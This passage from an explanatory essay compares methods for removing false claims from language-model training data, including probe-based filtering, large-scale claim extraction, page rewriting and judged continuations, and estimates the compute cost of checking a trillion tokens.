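Labels for falsehood would probably contain more mistakes than labels for medicine, and Rathi and Radford found that even a few random mistakes made filtering much less effective. With medicine, they could compensate by flagging more tokens, because a large enough model could learn the other subjects from the remaining text. Flagging more tokens for falsehood would remove true statements that sound like myths, and some of those may appear on very few pages.

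Removing bad explanations also doesn't supply good ones. One model was trained with medical tokens masked. When asked how adults get botulism, it listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. A model that had learned neither the toxin story nor a sound explanation might likewise produce another bad one.

It might also be worse at recognising the toxin story as false. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxic text. Their own models could still recognise medical text, but they think this is because the task only requires telling unfamiliar tokens from familiar ones. The toxin story uses familiar words, so the studies of toxic text are probably a better guide.

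### Filtering by a model's own beliefs

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* tested claim-level filtering. The researchers wanted three 7-billion-parameter chat models to make fewer false statements about people, plots and medical terms. They took either Wikipedia text or the models' own earlier answers, split the text into claims, and removed some of them. Another model joined the remaining claims into paragraphs, which the researchers used to fine-tune the chat models.

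The researchers compared two filters. The external filter kept a claim if the relevant Wikipedia article supported it. The internal filter used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is supported from a model's activations as it processes the claim. Here, the model "believes" a claim if the probe classifies it as supported. Shorter answers tend to be more accurate, so the researchers kept the same number of claims with each filter.

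The table shows the percentage of claims about medical terms that Wikipedia supported in the models' answers after fine-tuning.

| Training text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 34.6 | 43.6 | 33.2 |
| Wikipedia | 56.8 | 44.1 | 48.9 |
| Wikipedia, internal filter | 64.1 | 54.8 | 54.7 |
| Own answers, random claims | 41.1 | 47.9 | 41.2 |
| Own answers, external filter | 60.9 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
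| Own answers, internal filter | 68.8 | 60.7 | 65.1 |

On the models' own answers, the internal filter beat the external one by 0.1 to 7.9 points in all nine combinations of model and subject. This is surprising because the text the internal filter produced contained more unsupported claims.

According to the researchers, training on true but unfamiliar claims teaches a model to state details it hasn't learned, so it makes up details about other subjects too. The probe tends to remove unfamiliar claims, so the model trains on things it has already learned. Filtering Wikipedia's text with the probe also helped, although nearly all the claims it removed were presumably true, which supports this explanation. So does the finding that the internal filter generally helped most with subjects that rarely appear on the web. But the models became less informative. Mistral's biographies shrank from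 63 claims to about 11, and it declined to write 29% of the biographies.

The method is therefore better at drawing out information a model already contains than at finding out what is true. The researchers trained the probe on labels from Wikipedia, which ties it partly to an outside source, but it can use only the information in the model's activations. If a model had learned the toxin story from hundreds of pages, the probe might well classify it as true, and fine-tuning would then reinforce it. A model could become more accurate on average while the errors repeated most often in its training data became more entrenched.

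The method is also poorly suited to pretraining, because pretraining is meant to teach a model things it doesn't know. A developer could use a probe from a finished model to filter data for the next model, but the older model's errors would influence what the new one learned.

The probe would probably reject the health page's statement that the writer's uncle lived to 95, since no model has information about him. That would remove a bad argument, but only because the fact is unfamiliar, and the probe might reject a new clinical result for the same reason. An external checker with a good physiology textbook would be more likely to catch the toxin story. Rebuilding the page could introduce new errors. When the researchers tested their splitting and joining steps, only 93% to 94% of the claims in the rebuilt text were still supported.

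### Extracting claims on a large scale

Claim extraction already works on millions of documents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, extracted 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, or about 47 per article. In a check of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct, and the method found 87.6% of the facts in them. A fact can be a whole causal explanation, so the method could keep a claim and its "because" clause together, whereas most splitting methods separate them.

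A model then wrote new training text about individual facts. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of this text raised its accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 23.1% to 29.8%. Two methods that rewrite whole passages raised it to 25.7% and 26.4%.

The pipeline's verification step only checks that the source text supports each fact. This is reasonable for Wikipedia, but the toxin story on the health page would also pass because it appears in the source text. The pipeline could then repeat the story in summaries, paraphrases, and questions and answers.

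### Rewriting the page

A model could also replace a bad reason with a good one. In *Recycling the Web*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite web pages, including many that a quality classifier would have rejected. They presented each page as a draft and asked the model to plan like an expert, then write an improved version with "more coherent and in-depth reasoning". They didn't ask it to check whether the draft was true. They also asked for a version at least as long as the original, which discourages deleting a bad reason without replacing it.

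The researchers ranked the rewritten and original pages with DCLM-style classifiers and combined the top 10% of each. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the MMLU score from 32.6% to 44.7%, while training on twice as many original pages raised it only to 35.6%. About 82% of the selected rewritten pages came from originals outside the top 10%, and a page's classifier scores before and after rewriting were almost uncorrelated. Good prose may be a weak sign that a writer checked the facts, but rewriting removes that sign.

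The model's accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 23.4% to 26.6%. The prompt lets Llama add its own knowledge, so the improvement may come from that knowledge rather than from corrections to the pages. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting could introduce false statements and suggest that future projects verify the results.

In one of their examples, rewriting made an argument more fluent and more confident without adding the evidence it lacked. The original page claims that surgery designed to limit blood loss saves money. It is garbled, refers to a "blood transplant" and contains stray Serbian search phrases. The rewritten version fixes these problems and adds a relevant benefit, a lower risk of complications from transfusions. It also claims more confidently that such surgery can "significantly lower the financial burden" on patients and healthcare systems, but neither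 version gives any figures on cost.

On the health page, a good model might replace the toxin story with the page's own point about blood pressure. It might also explain which toxins supposedly leave through the skin, because the prompt tells it to deepen the reasoning. It could cut the story about the uncle as a digression, or turn it into a general remark that active people often live into their nineties, which would be harder to recognise as an anecdote. Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how often any of this happened. A model asked only to restate the page in an encyclopedic style would probably keep both reasons, and that kind of rewriting also tends to raise quality scores.

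Rewriting a small share of the data may not be enough. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, describes generating new versions of factual pages, particularly from Russian-language encyclopedias. Longer training runs that mixed these with much more text didn't produce the expected gains on factual questions. The developers then did the same for a broader collection of factual pages, which they list among the largest contributors to the final model's improvement.

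### Judging what the model writes

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, keep the original page and judge the model's own continuations of it. In their factuality experiment, training worked as follows:

1. A model with 1.4 billion parameters reads part of a page and writes 16 continuations of 128 tokens each.
2. A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gives each continuation a factuality score: 1 if it finds no false statements, 0.5 if it finds a possible one and 0 if it finds a definite one. It also scores the quality of the writing.
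3. Training makes the best continuation more likely and the worst less likely.

The small model's average score on factuality tests rose from 42.3 to 57.6, compared with 44.0 after ordinary training on the same dataset. GPT-OSS-120B also graded several of the tests, so part of the gain may reflect its grading biases. But the small model also improved from 22.4% to 27.7% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which doesn't need a model to grade it.

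The weakness is that the judge's instructions tell it to assume the page's own continuation is accurate. Suppose the model is given "Exercise lowers the risk of heart disease because" from the health page. If it continues with the toxin story, the judge can mark this as correct because it matches the page. If it writes that sweat doesn't remove toxins, the judge could mark that as a definite error because it contradicts the page. The instructions also let the judge use general knowledge, so it might get both cases right, but they don't tell it what to do when the page is wrong.

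A developer could easily change that instruction. Tan and colleagues' safety experiments suggest a further improvement. In those experiments, a second model could keep the unsafe beginning of a text and rewrite the rest, so that the small model learned to continue bad text well. On the health page, the same method would keep the true claim and the word "because" and replace only the reason. Tan and colleagues didn't use a rewriter in their factuality experiments.

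### The cost of checking a trillion tokens

The cost of checking every claim depends mainly on how many claims there are and how much the checking model writes about each. The following estimate uses these assumptions:

- **Pages:** The average page has 1,451 tokens, as the best original pages did in Nguyen and colleagues' data. A trillion tokens is then about 690 million pages.
- **Claims:** Each page makes 47 claims, the average for Wikipedia articles in AFCS. That gives about 32 billion claims, or one for every 31 tokens.
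- **Writing:** The model uses 20 tokens to restate a claim so that it stands alone and 50 to judge it.
- **Speed:** Writing 100 billion tokens takes 88,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, the figure that Nguyen and colleagues give for a 70-billion-parameter model.
- **Price:** A GPU-hour costs $2. This is a round number chosen for the example.

The model would then write about 2.25 trillion tokens, which would take 2 million GPU-hours and cost about $4 million. The length of the judgement makes a large difference:

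| Tokens used to judge each claim | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5, a bare verdict | 0.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 50, a short explanation | 2.0 million | $4 million |
| 500, longer reasoning | 14.7 million | $29 million |

These figures would roughly double for pages as dense as the health page, which has a claim every 15 tokens. Finding and reading evidence for each claim would raise them further, while using a smaller model would lower them.

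For comparison, training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ operations. If a GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, that is about 290,000 GPU-hours, so checking the text with short explanations would take about seven times as much compute as training on it once. A small laboratory would find this hard to justify. But a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 350 million GPU-hours, and checking 30 trillion tokens would add about 17% to that. The developer could then reuse the checked text for later models.

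Cleaning only the text used late in training would take less work, but might not work well. Rathi and Radford found that filtering that began 40% of the way through training was about a tenth as effective as filtering from the start.

The checker's mistakes could matter more than its cost. The external filter in the factuality study agreed with human labels on 83% of biographical claims. If 5% of the 32 billion claims were false and a checker were right 83% of the time on both true and false ones, it would remove 1.3 billion false claims and 5.2 billion true ones. The share of false claims would fall from 5% to about 1%, but four out of five claims removed would be true. A more accurate checker would do better, especially if it removed only the claims it rated most likely to be false.

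Judging the reasons given for claims as well would add little compute. If one claim in ten came with a reason, and judging each reason took another 50 tokens, this would add about 140,000 GPU-hours. But the developer would first need a standard for deciding whether a reason supports a claim, which fact-checkers still lack.
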